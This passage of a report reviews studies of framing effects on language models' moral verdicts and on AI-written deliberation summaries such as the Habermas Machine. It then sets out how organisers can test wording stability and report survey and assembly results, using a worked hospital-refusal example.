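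Omission bias is easy to confuse with a tendency to answer "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model has to say whether the driver will tell him to proceed. In the second, the friend will act unless the driver stops him, and the model has to say whether the driver will do so. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so Lee and colleagues count it as omission bias. The rate of this bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

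In both versions, however, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that tends to say "no" would get the same score as one that tends to favor inaction. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend carry on?", where doing nothing requires a "yes", would separate the two biases. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on those and 12% on a random sample of the rest.

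A model with a low omission bias can also be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent. Its preferred outcome stayed the same in 71% of pairs, compared with 84% for Llama 3.1 70B, which had a higher omission bias.

Models also need to respond to changes that matter. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models and 132 people on dilemmas that set a moral rule against some benefit from breaking it. Some versions spelled out the benefit, some described the victim's suffering vividly, and some replaced a stranger with a relative. The first two changes are close to emphasis frames, since the outcomes stay the same. The third changes a fact, though people disagree about how much it should count.

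Nearly all the models' answers shifted toward breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. For most models, the shift was largest when the text spelled out the benefit. People responded most to the relative (12 points), then to the suffering (about 10), and least to the benefit (8).

Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond more like people when the dilemmas were changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people's view in only 35% of the 20 dilemmas in the human survey, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini, but OpenHermes tracked people's responses to the benefit and suffering versions more closely. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the models, but matching a survey with one wording is not enough reason for organisers to choose a model as a simulated respondent.

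### Whether reasoning acts as a refinement

Many models can reason at length before they answer, which should shrink the framing gap if it works as reflection is supposed to. Elkins and Chun's most encouraging result came from Grok 4.1, whose largest swing across the four wordings fell from 47 points without reasoning to 20 with it, a reduction of 57%. With only 14 dilemmas, the confidence intervals overlap, so the true reduction could be much smaller. Reasoning may help because part of the task is logical, and a model that works through what "should not" means is less likely to reject a statement it agrees with.

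Everyday dilemmas have no such logical trap, and reasoning helped less with them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 texts to the reasoning models o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. These models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts, not far below the 22% to 28% that the ordinary models changed between structured formats. The two groups consisted mostly of different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

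The reasoning of three of these models was available, and in 46% of cases it included some checking, such as reconsidering a first impression. Verdicts agreed across formats for 38% of the dilemmas that prompted checking in every format, and for 76% of those that never prompted it. Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the changes of verdict, because when one model checked its answer to a dilemma, the others usually did too. The difference in agreement therefore doesn't mean that checking makes verdicts less steady, though checking evidently did not resolve the hard cases.

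*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the same five models with reasoning switched on and off: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts on 100 scenarios. Without reasoning, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of ten paraphrased dilemmas, so consistency had almost no room to improve. With reasoning, Claude and DeepSeek fell from ten consistent dilemmas to nine.

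The models had more room to improve when Madur changed details such as a person's nationality or religion. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's inconsistent verdicts fell from three dilemmas in ten to one, and those of GPT-5.5 and Qwen fell from two to one. This is promising, but differences of one or two dilemmas could be due to chance. The amount of reasoning also varied, from an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Sauter and Schirmer likewise found only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on in their test of context.

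The kind of reasoning also seems to affect omission bias. Lee and colleagues found that the bias fell on average when models reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering. It rose when models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, or imagined the situation with the default reversed. They suggest that a model that chooses inaction early may go on to justify it. However, some of the improvement came from models answering "yes" to both versions instead of "no" to both, which is no more consistent.

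Training a model to argue about morality can make its judgments less sensitive to the order of the options but more sensitive to framing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on moral arguments it had scored itself gave stable answers when the options were swapped. But it accepted the user's framing of a situation slightly more often than before, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%, an increase that a test of option order alone would not have detected.

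Even the newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have already been succeeded, and the figures may not hold for their successors. Organisers therefore need to run the test on the exact model and prompt they intend to use, and again whenever either changes. This is much cheaper than repeating an assembly. Madur's 3,000 model calls cost about $30 and took about an hour. The same number of calls would cover 75 dilemmas with two wordings and two option orders, repeating each combination ten times.

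## Testing summaries and group statements written by language models

A language model can also turn participants' written opinions into a summary of what they think, or into a group statement they can endorse as a common position, instead of giving its own verdict. The wording of the question can influence the opinions people write, and the model's wording can affect the result again when it rephrases them.

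Public participation projects already commonly use AI to find patterns in people's comments and summarise them. Tools for this were among the most widespread in the 50 cases from 22 countries that Bertelsmann Stiftung collected with the OECD and describes in *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026).

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for writing group statements is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

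1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that members will see.
5. Members rank these statements, then privately criticise the winner.
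6. The system writes revised statements using the criticisms, and members vote again.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member of each group as a mediator and offered them a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), and length improved ratings, but even after adjustment for length, members endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. Revised statements were preferred to the initial ones in 64% to 68% of choices.

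Groups were also less divided afterwards. The difference between the shares of members on the two sides of an issue grew by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. However, groups that read different wordings of a question could each unite around a different answer. The published studies compare mediators and versions of a statement, but not wordings of the same question.

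*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in earlier systems had to read, write and return as the discussion developed. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that transcribes small-group conversations and analyses them while the participants are still in the room, so that they can correct its interpretation. Their corrections should catch misreadings, but people who see only one accurate analysis can't tell how they would have reacted to another accurate one.

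### Where wording enters, and how to test it

| Where wording enters | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The question put to participants | Collect opinions from separate groups under two equivalent wordings | The gap in positions taken by the statements, next to the gap in raw opinion |
| The order of opinions in the prompt | Give the model the same opinions in different orders | Changes in position, and whether coverage of a view depends on its place |
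| The instruction to the model | Paraphrase the instruction | Changes in position and in the number of minority views covered |
| The sampling of candidates | Run the whole system again with nothing changed | The noise floor for position and coverage, and endorsement of the different winners |
| The phrasing of the final text | Show different people two equally faithful versions | The difference in endorsement |

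Coders who do not know which variant they are reading can record each text's position by classifying it as favouring one side, favouring the other or reporting a divided group. To measure coverage, they should list the distinct views and reasons in the original opinions before reading any summary, then check which ones each summary includes. Measuring endorsement requires asking people whether they would accept the text as the group's statement.

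Repeated runs should come first, as they should when testing a model's own verdicts, but they can miss a framing that the model never produces. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates among its candidate statements but had no mechanism to make them diverse, and it recommends that candidates explore different framings and compromises. If every candidate presents the hospital case as a matter of the patient's rights, voters cannot choose one that starts from her chance of survival. Organisers can check for this by writing a faithful candidate with the missing emphasis, adding it to the pool and seeing whether it wins.

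### The question put to participants

Even a model that reports opinions accurately can enlarge a framing gap, just as majority voting can in small groups. If the model writes a statement for each group of five people and always adopts the majority's position, the 20-point gap between framings in the earlier hospital example (62% against 42%) grows to about 36 points in the statements.

The effect could be larger in a consultation with several tiers. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose that 1,000 residents could work at 100 virtual tables of ten. A model would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of tables, then among the clusters, and residents could check the statements at each level. But if five of the statements in the example were combined into one that again kept only the majority's position, the gap would reach about 62 points. A statement such as "three of us would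 respect the refusal and two would override it" avoids this, because the next tier can still see how many people disagreed.

The prompt usually repeats the question, so its wording can influence the model as well as the participants. Researchers can separate the two influences by collecting opinions under each wording and having the model write a statement from each set twice, once with each wording in the prompt. If the statement changes when only the wording in the prompt changes, the model has added its own wording effect.

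Some systems reword the question during the discussion. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025), a model proposes a consensus text in a group chat and chooses among five strategies if someone rejects it. One is to rephrase the question to make it "more agreeable or clearer". A clearer question may resolve a misunderstanding, but people who accept a text after the question has become more agreeable may be answering a different question. The experiment measured success by how similar the final text was to participants' opinions, which can't distinguish these cases. Asking everyone the original question again at the end would help to tell them apart.

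### The order of the opinions

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested how the order of news articles about abortion affects summaries of them. Each of 40 sets contained three articles, one supportive of abortion rights, one opposed and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to represent all sides fairly, summarised every set in all six possible orders.

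The summaries scored as closer in meaning to whichever article came first, whatever its stance. The effect was modest, with position explaining 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Position had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual support. None of the three measures shows whether a reader would have noticed a change in the balance between the sides.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports minimal position effects when eight open-weight models summarized political news, whether the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning articles came first. This may not conflict with Ma's result, because the 2026 comparison was based on shared wording, a measure on which Ma also found no significant effect.

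The largest study of opinion summaries, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), reports order bias in its introduction, but its analysis found no consistent effect. The study tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and checked whether summaries represented comments better or worse the later they appeared. It averaged results over blocks of 20 places, which could have hidden an advantage for the first comment. It also compared different comments in different places, and moving the same comment around would be a more direct test.

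Testing whether the order of opinions affects a model's statement is easy with a small group. Five opinions have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put each opinion in each position once. With ten runs per rotation, a researcher has 50 statements and can check whether an opinion gets more coverage when it comes first. If it does, the organisers can reshuffle the opinions for each candidate statement, so that no participant always benefits from being early in the list.

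### The instruction

Ma asked for a neutral overview. By contrast, a prompt in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instructs the model to write "a short, strong opinion that reflects a single, clear stance" and not to list several viewpoints. That is reasonable there because the model writes for one subgroup at a time and other statements represent the rest. If an organiser used the same prompt for a whole divided group, the statement would probably leave out the minority's view.

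These two instructions set different tasks, so their outputs should differ. A test of wording should compare paraphrases of one task, such as "represent all sides fairly" and "give a fair account of every side". Organisers still have to justify the task. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Palomo Hernández argues that a system's optimisation target, training data and method of combining preferences all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Another critic, Volpe, objects that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

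### How often summaries change the framing

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average, and the rate ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model and the material.

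Most changes were to or from neutral. Summaries reversed positive and negative in 0.1% to 4% of cases. Similarly, the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often moved to "uncertain" but rarely from "yes" to "no". Some of the changes in the summaries are probably classification errors. The models that wrote the summaries, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3, are also old, so current systems could have quite different rates.

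Tone is a poor guide to framing in a moral debate, because someone can argue warmly or angrily for the same position, and two summaries with the same tone can stress different reasons. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) used a broader definition in *Frame In, Frame Out*, counting a summary as framed if its emphasis, omissions or choice of words favour an interpretation. In one of their examples, a human summary reports that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a system's summary describes a growing scandal.

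One study examined 15,499 one-sentence news summaries by 27 systems, using three models to apply the definition of framing and two experts to check a sample. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed stories more than human writers did. About 53% of the human summaries of political news contained framing, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. Training on the same collection of news summaries was associated with less framing.

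This study measures how often summaries contain framing, but a framed summary may faithfully repeat the framing of the article, so the study does not show how often a model introduces it. To measure change in a consultation, coders could record the main reason in each opinion and the reason that comes first in the summary. If three of five people mainly cite the patient's right to choose and the summary opens with her chance of survival, the emphasis has changed even if every sentence is accurate.

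### Minority views and automated judges

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of this kind. For each of ten questions on subjects such as refugees, vaccination and tipping, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from subsets of these 3,000 opinions.

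Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, six for each. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with another summary on the same question.

Ordinary language models were poor substitutes for these judges. When they rated the same summaries, their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings on any of the four criteria. A smaller model trained on the human ratings did better, averaging about 0.48. No model could have matched the human ratings perfectly, because each came from one person with one opinion, but a correlation of 0.48 still leaves a lot of room for error. The trained model's ranking of the five summarising models on representativeness correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, but with only five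 models that could easily be chance.

The findings on minorities depend on this trained judge, which scored how well 18 models' summaries represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Minority opinions scored lower under two definitions of a minority.

| Who counted as a minority | Tariffs | How AI has changed people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | Up to 0.08 lower | About 0.02 lower |
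| People whose text was unusual for their side or topic | 0.03 lower | 0.04 lower |

Across all ten questions, the average gap was about 0.036 for unusual texts, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions. The scale spans eight points of the original ratings, so 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale that people used. The gap was small but appeared with every model.

It is less clear that leaving out unusual opinions is unfair. The unusual texts included one from a person who valued AI for advice on fermenting kombucha, and a short summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably omit that. People with unusual texts also did not necessarily hold minority positions, since on tariffs the method looked for unusual reasoning within each side. The automated judge may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, and comparison with randomly chosen opinions would not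 reveal this. Ratings from people who hold minority positions would be better evidence.

The Habermas Machine did better by a different measure. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning, and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the initial statements prompted more criticism from the minority. But one dissenter in a group of five is much harder to overlook than one among 1,000.

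Testing whether a summary covers participants' views requires a standard chosen in advance. Organisers might require a summary to mention every position held by at least 5% of participants, with approximate numbers. They could then check whether rewording the question or the instruction causes any of those positions to disappear from the summary.

### How readers respond to different summaries

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, each type of summary moved readers' attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in its direction, leaving the two groups about half a standard deviation apart. Support for related policies fell after the harm summary but did not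 rise significantly after the benefit summary.

These emphasis frames differed in content, so they were not two faithful accounts of the same opinions. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did rank several statements written from the same opinions, and the data are public, but those statements could differ in content as well as emphasis. A researcher would have to hold the content fixed to isolate the effect of emphasis.

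Suppose five people write opinions on whether the hospital may override the patient's refusal of an amputation.

| Person | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Ana | Respect the refusal. She understands her condition, and it is her body. |
| Ben | Respect it, but keep offering the operation in case she changes her mind. |
| Chloe | Respect it, once someone has checked that nobody pressured her. |
| Dev | Override it. The operation would probably save her life. |
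| Ella | I can't decide. |

Two models might summarise them like this:

- **Choice first:** "Most of us would respect the patient's refusal, because she understands her condition and it is her body. Some of us want safeguards, such as a renewed offer of the operation or a check that nobody pressured her. One of us would override the refusal because the operation would probably save her life, and one is undecided."
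- **Survival first:** "One of us would override the patient's refusal because the operation would probably save her life, and one is undecided. Some of us want safeguards, such as a renewed offer of the operation or a check that nobody pressured her. Most of us would respect the refusal, because she understands her condition and it is her body."

Both texts contain the same positions and reasons, and they are almost equally long. The test could then proceed in five steps.

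1. Ask the five writers, and raters from both sides of the question, whether each text is faithful to the opinions. Revise any text that fails.
2. Recruit new readers and record their own view of the case before they see either text.
3. Show each reader the five opinions and one randomly chosen text. Ask separately whether it is a fair account and whether they would endorse it as a basis for the hospital's policy.
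4. Give a third group a control text that wrongly reports a majority for overriding the refusal. Ratings of fairness should fall sharply.
5. Finally, show readers of the faithful texts the other version and ask which they prefer.

If 65% of readers would endorse one text and 55% the other, the study needs about 375 readers per text for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would show how emphasis affects endorsement only for this pair of texts.

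### What high endorsement leaves open

Suppose organisers had published only the choice-first text, and 80% of readers had endorsed it. The text would have been widely acceptable, but people can endorse more than one statement. If 80% would also have endorsed the survival-first text, at least 60% would have endorsed both. The organisers couldn't tell from the first result which text those readers would have preferred.

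A vote among candidate statements gives better evidence, but only about the candidates in the vote. In the Habermas Machine, a second model predicts how members would rank the statements the first model writes, and most are removed before members see them. A faithful statement may be missing because the first model did not write it, or because the second wrongly predicted that people would dislike it. Members preferred the human mediator's statement to the model's 44% of the time, so even the losing statements had considerable support.

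Optimising for endorsement can also favour statements that commit the group to very little. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that large groups might end up with short, bland statements. Almost everyone could endorse "the hospital should take both the patient's wishes and her health seriously", but a surgeon could not use it to decide whether to operate.

The choice between two acceptable texts matters if readers draw different conclusions from them. A hospital board that read the choice-first version might tell doctors to stop raising the operation once a patient has refused, while a board that read the other version might tell them to ask again every day. In the final step of the test, organisers could ask readers which of these policies their text supports. If 80% endorse each text but readers of the two texts infer different policies, the endorsement figures cannot justify either policy.

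## Interpreting, reporting and correcting the result

A small framing gap is reassuring because a large one is evidence of error. This idea is the basis of the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's general argument about moral intuitions, which are moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton sets out the argument in five steps.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need support from other beliefs.
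2. A moral intuition is unreliable wherever framing affects it.
3. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in many situations.
4. People ought to be aware of this.
5. In such situations, then, a moral intuition needs support from other beliefs.

Someone who has one of these intuitions, such as that it is wrong to override the patient's refusal, may well be right, but she can't defend her view just by saying that it seems obvious.

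Sinnott-Armstrong extends the argument to intuitions that nobody has tested. In a passage in the lecture slides *Framing Effects*, he proposes that people assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general, and apply it to each intuition until they have reason to think it is less likely to be wrong. A stability test can provide such a reason. If several wordings of the hospital question all produce about the same answer, framing effects on other questions give much less reason to doubt this one.

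Demaree-Cotton replies that framing effects make a belief unreliable only if the frame is sufficiently likely to have determined it, meaning that the person would have believed the opposite if the frame alone had changed. She estimates this probability from the gap between groups given different frames. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% under another, the probability is 70%. In the studies she collected, it averaged about 20%, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had given 45% as an example of too high a probability of error. Demaree-Cotton also suspects that everyday judgments are steadier, because most of the experiments used strange dilemmas on which people have weak views.

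McDonald and colleagues reject this estimate. It is at best an upper limit, because the difference between two groups shows only the net change in judgments. Researchers can count how many people change their judgment by giving the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

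Some people would change their answers even if the frame stayed the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The layout of the cases varied each time, so order effects could explain some of these changes.

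In the hospital example, 62% approve of overriding the refusal under one wording and 42% under the other. As many as 80% of respondents might give the same answer to both, and each of them might be justified in trusting that answer, but the majority judgment would still depend on the wording.

### If there is no opinion beneath the wording

Daniel Kahneman suggested a more radical interpretation in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He thought that in some cases people have no underlying preference for a frame to distort, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance".

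Margin Notes' chapter summary *Frames and Reality* describes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Tax law can treat childless families as the standard and give parents an exemption, or treat families with children as the standard and charge childless ones a surcharge. Most people would refuse to give rich parents a larger exemption than poor parents, and would also refuse to charge a poor childless couple as much as a rich one. But the exemption and the surcharge are both the difference between what families with and without children pay at a given income. The first preference requires this difference to be no greater for the rich than for the poor, and the second requires it to be greater for the rich. A wish to favour the poor therefore can't settle how large the difference should be.

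If Kahneman is right about a question, and people have no underlying opinion on it, the test still measures how much the result depends on wording. But neither a single version of the question nor an average over several can show what the group really thinks. A refinement that closes the gap between versions has helped people form an opinion rather than uncovered one they already had. How they formed it then matters more, because there is no earlier opinion to check the result against.

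This is unlikely to be true of everyone. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study what researchers can infer about preferences when choices vary with the frame, starting with people who choose the same option in every frame. In the hospital example, suppose the wording shifts nobody in the opposite direction from the group. Then 42% approve under both wordings, 38% disapprove under both, and 20% change their answer with the wording. Kahneman's suggestion might apply to the last 20%, but the other 80% appear to have a view. Organisers can report these three figures instead of assigning everyone to one side.

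### When a steady result is no better

A refinement can also close the gap between wordings without improving anyone's judgment. For example, members of a group may conform because they don't want to disagree in public. The gap will then be small in a show of hands but larger in private ballots, and it may return when organisers ask members again a few weeks later.

The reasons members give can also help distinguish persuasion from conformity. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that opinion change after deliberation is related to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. Members who were persuaded this way should be able to name the argument that changed their minds, while members who conformed are more likely to mention what everyone else thought. Private ballots are still better evidence, because people can come up with a reason after changing their minds.

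A group statement may be stable because it is too vague to disagree with. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example of "the wage should be fair", which may have high support but score low on quality. A statement has this problem if people who want opposite policies all endorse it. Control variants can also reveal the problem. If everyone accepts the same statement whether the patient is lucid or delirious, it gives the hospital no guidance on a difference that should matter.

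A language model can do a quick first check for ambiguity. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rate a group statement from 1 (a definite position with concrete details) to 7 (almost no clear position). A statement that balances several views so that its overall stance is unclear scores 4, so an accurate report that three members would respect the refusal and two would override it might count as ambiguous. Raters should judge separately whether a text is vague and whether it reports a disagreement.

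The third possibility is that everyone read the same briefing. The political scientist Barisione (2012) argues in *Framing a Deliberation* that organisers frame an issue when they decide what it is about and which options are open, even if they present arguments on both sides. He distinguishes counterarguments, which accept that definition of the issue, from counterframes, which offer another. A briefing on the hospital case might present five arguments for the operation and five against, all about the patient's chance of survival. It would look balanced, but it would lack a counterframe, such as the question of who has the right to decide what happens to her body.

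Organisers can detect this problem by comparing groups that received different briefings. The sign is that results differ a lot between those groups but little between ballot wordings. Changing only the wording of the final ballot can't reveal the problem, because every member has received the same briefing. If organisers can afford only one assembly, they can compare members' written reasons with those of people who never saw the briefing. A reason that is common outside the assembly but absent inside it suggests that the briefing left something out.

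### When the answer should move

Perfectly steady answers would be a fault if the variants gave people different reasons. Suppose one version of the hospital question mentions that the patient has two young children. Keswani and colleagues included the number of dependent children in their kidney cases because people consider it morally relevant. A respondent who becomes more willing to override the refusal after reading this detail may be mistaken, but she isn't responding to wording alone.

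If the versions differ only in emphasis, for example because one gives the patient's children more prominence, refinement should shrink the gap between the answers. If they differ in fact, because the patient has children in one version and none in the other, people who think this matters should continue to answer differently. The researcher should record which kind of difference it is before collecting answers. Otherwise it is too easy to call an unwelcome change in answers a framing effect and a welcome one a response to reasons.

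Changes over time also need careful interpretation. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others changed their answers more randomly. Random changes are noise, but someone who uses fewer features may have decided what matters or may just be tired. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they should ask participants who changed their minds why they did.

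### What to do with each outcome

Before the test, the organisers should choose the largest gap they could accept. An output counts as stable if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within that limit, and as unstable if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive and the organisers should treat the output as untested. They should also check that the control variants moved answers in the predicted direction, because they should not proceed with an output that fails to reflect relevant facts.

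1. **Both outputs are stable.** Wording gives no reason to prefer the refined output, so the organisers can choose on other grounds, such as cost or how well informed people were. If 70% of raw opinion and 40% of refined opinion favour a policy under every wording, they should publish both figures and find out what changed people's minds.
2. **Only the refined output is stable.** They should look for conformity, vagueness and a shared briefing, and check that the gap shrank in log-odds as well as in percentage points. If the output passes, they can use it, but they should still publish the raw gap so that readers know how much depended on the refinement.
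3. **Neither output is stable.** They should not announce a single verdict. They can correct the question and test it again, or report a narrower conclusion that holds under every wording, such as opposition to overriding a refusal when the operation has only a 5% chance of success. They can also ask which considerations matter. In a study that Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses, framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case were relevant.
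4. **Refinement makes the gap larger.** They should set the refined output aside and find the stage at which the gap grew. If members' private opinions are no further apart than before, the voting rule is probably responsible, and the organisers can report the private votes instead. If the opinions themselves have moved apart, raw opinion is the safer guide, provided that it is stable or that they report its range.

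### Corrections and their costs

| Correction | Where it fits best | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise wording and order, then average | Surveys with several reasonable wordings | Nobody's opinion becomes steadier, and the average depends on the mix of versions |
| Show both descriptions | Equivalency frames, such as survival and death rates | The question is longer, and one description still has to come first |
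| Mix frames within groups | Assemblies and other discussions | Organisers have to prepare several briefings, and members may converge by conforming |
| Reword the question | Misunderstandings and loaded terms | Organisers need new answers, which they can't compare directly with the old ones |

If interviews show that people misunderstand the question, it makes sense to reword it first, because averaging the results of a misleading version and a clear one reduces the error without removing it. The organisers should choose the new wording for its clarity, without looking at how much support each possible wording produces. They can then state both descriptions, which removed most of the framing gap in Druckman's experiment, and randomise any remaining choices, such as which description comes first.

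Mixing frames is worth the extra work when people will meet anyway. Barisione adds that participants should be able to redefine the issue during the discussion, which a fixed agenda and ballot may not allow. Redefining the issue can produce a better question than the organisers wrote, but it makes the result harder to compare with the survey.

### An example with five variants

Suppose a health authority surveys 2,000 people on whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal, and randomly assigns 400 to each of five versions of the question.

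| Version | Support for overriding |
|---|---|
| "80% survive", with "override" as the first option | 58% |
| The same, with "respect" as the first option | 55% |
| The same as the first version, but beginning "To save her life" | 61% |
| The same as the first version, but with "20% die" | 49% |
| The same as the first version, but on a Thursday instead of a Tuesday | 57% |

The mean is 56%, the range is 12 points, and four of the five versions show a majority. With 400 people per version, chance alone would produce an average range of about 6 points. A range of at least 12 points would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so wording almost certainly had some effect. The evidence that the majority reverses is weaker, because the fifth version's 49% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

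The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 54% to 58%, but it reflects only chance variation in who was sampled. The mean also depends on which versions of the question the authority chose. Four of the five give the survival rate and one gives the death rate. If the two descriptions were weighted equally, average support would be about 53%, with an interval from about 51% to 56%.

A good summary would therefore be "Support ranged from 49% to 61% across five wordings and averaged 56%. It was lowest when the question included the death rate." Reporting only that "56% of the public support overriding refusals" would be a poor summary because it omits this variation.

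Suppose the authority had announced before the survey that it would recommend overriding if the whole interval for the mean was above 50% and at least four of the five versions showed a majority in favour. The result meets both conditions, so the authority would recommend overriding. The condition on the mean is necessary because four majorities out of five are weak evidence by themselves. If opinion were evenly split under every wording, chance would produce at least four majorities in favour about 19% of the time.

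A rule requiring a majority under every version would lead to no recommendation, and the hospital would continue to respect refusals. Either rule is defensible, but someone who had already seen the figures could choose whichever gave the answer they wanted. The choice should depend on the stakes. An amputation is irreversible and this patient has refused it, so the stricter rule seems better here. The more lenient rule would be enough for a decision the hospital could easily reverse, such as a trial of longer visiting hours.

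### A reporting template

The right-hand column uses the five-variant survey, with the stricter rule.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The question and who answered it | May the hospital override the refusal? 2,000 people, 400 per version |
| The decision rule, and when the organisers fixed it | A majority under every version, otherwise no change; fixed before the survey |
| Every version in full, and how people were assigned to them | Five versions, assigned at random |
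| Support under each version | 58%, 55%, 61%, 49% and 57% |
| Mean, with its interval and weighting | 56% (54% to 58%), with each version counted equally |
| Range, and the average range expected from chance | 12 points, compared with about 6 |
| Number of versions with a majority | Four of five |
| Control variants, with predicted and observed changes | None, so the survey does not show whether answers respond to relevant facts |
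| The same figures after refinement | None, so the survey does not show whether discussion would reduce the range |
| Checks for conformity, vagueness and a shared briefing | Not applicable without a refinement |
| Decision | No recommendation; the hospital continues to respect refusals |
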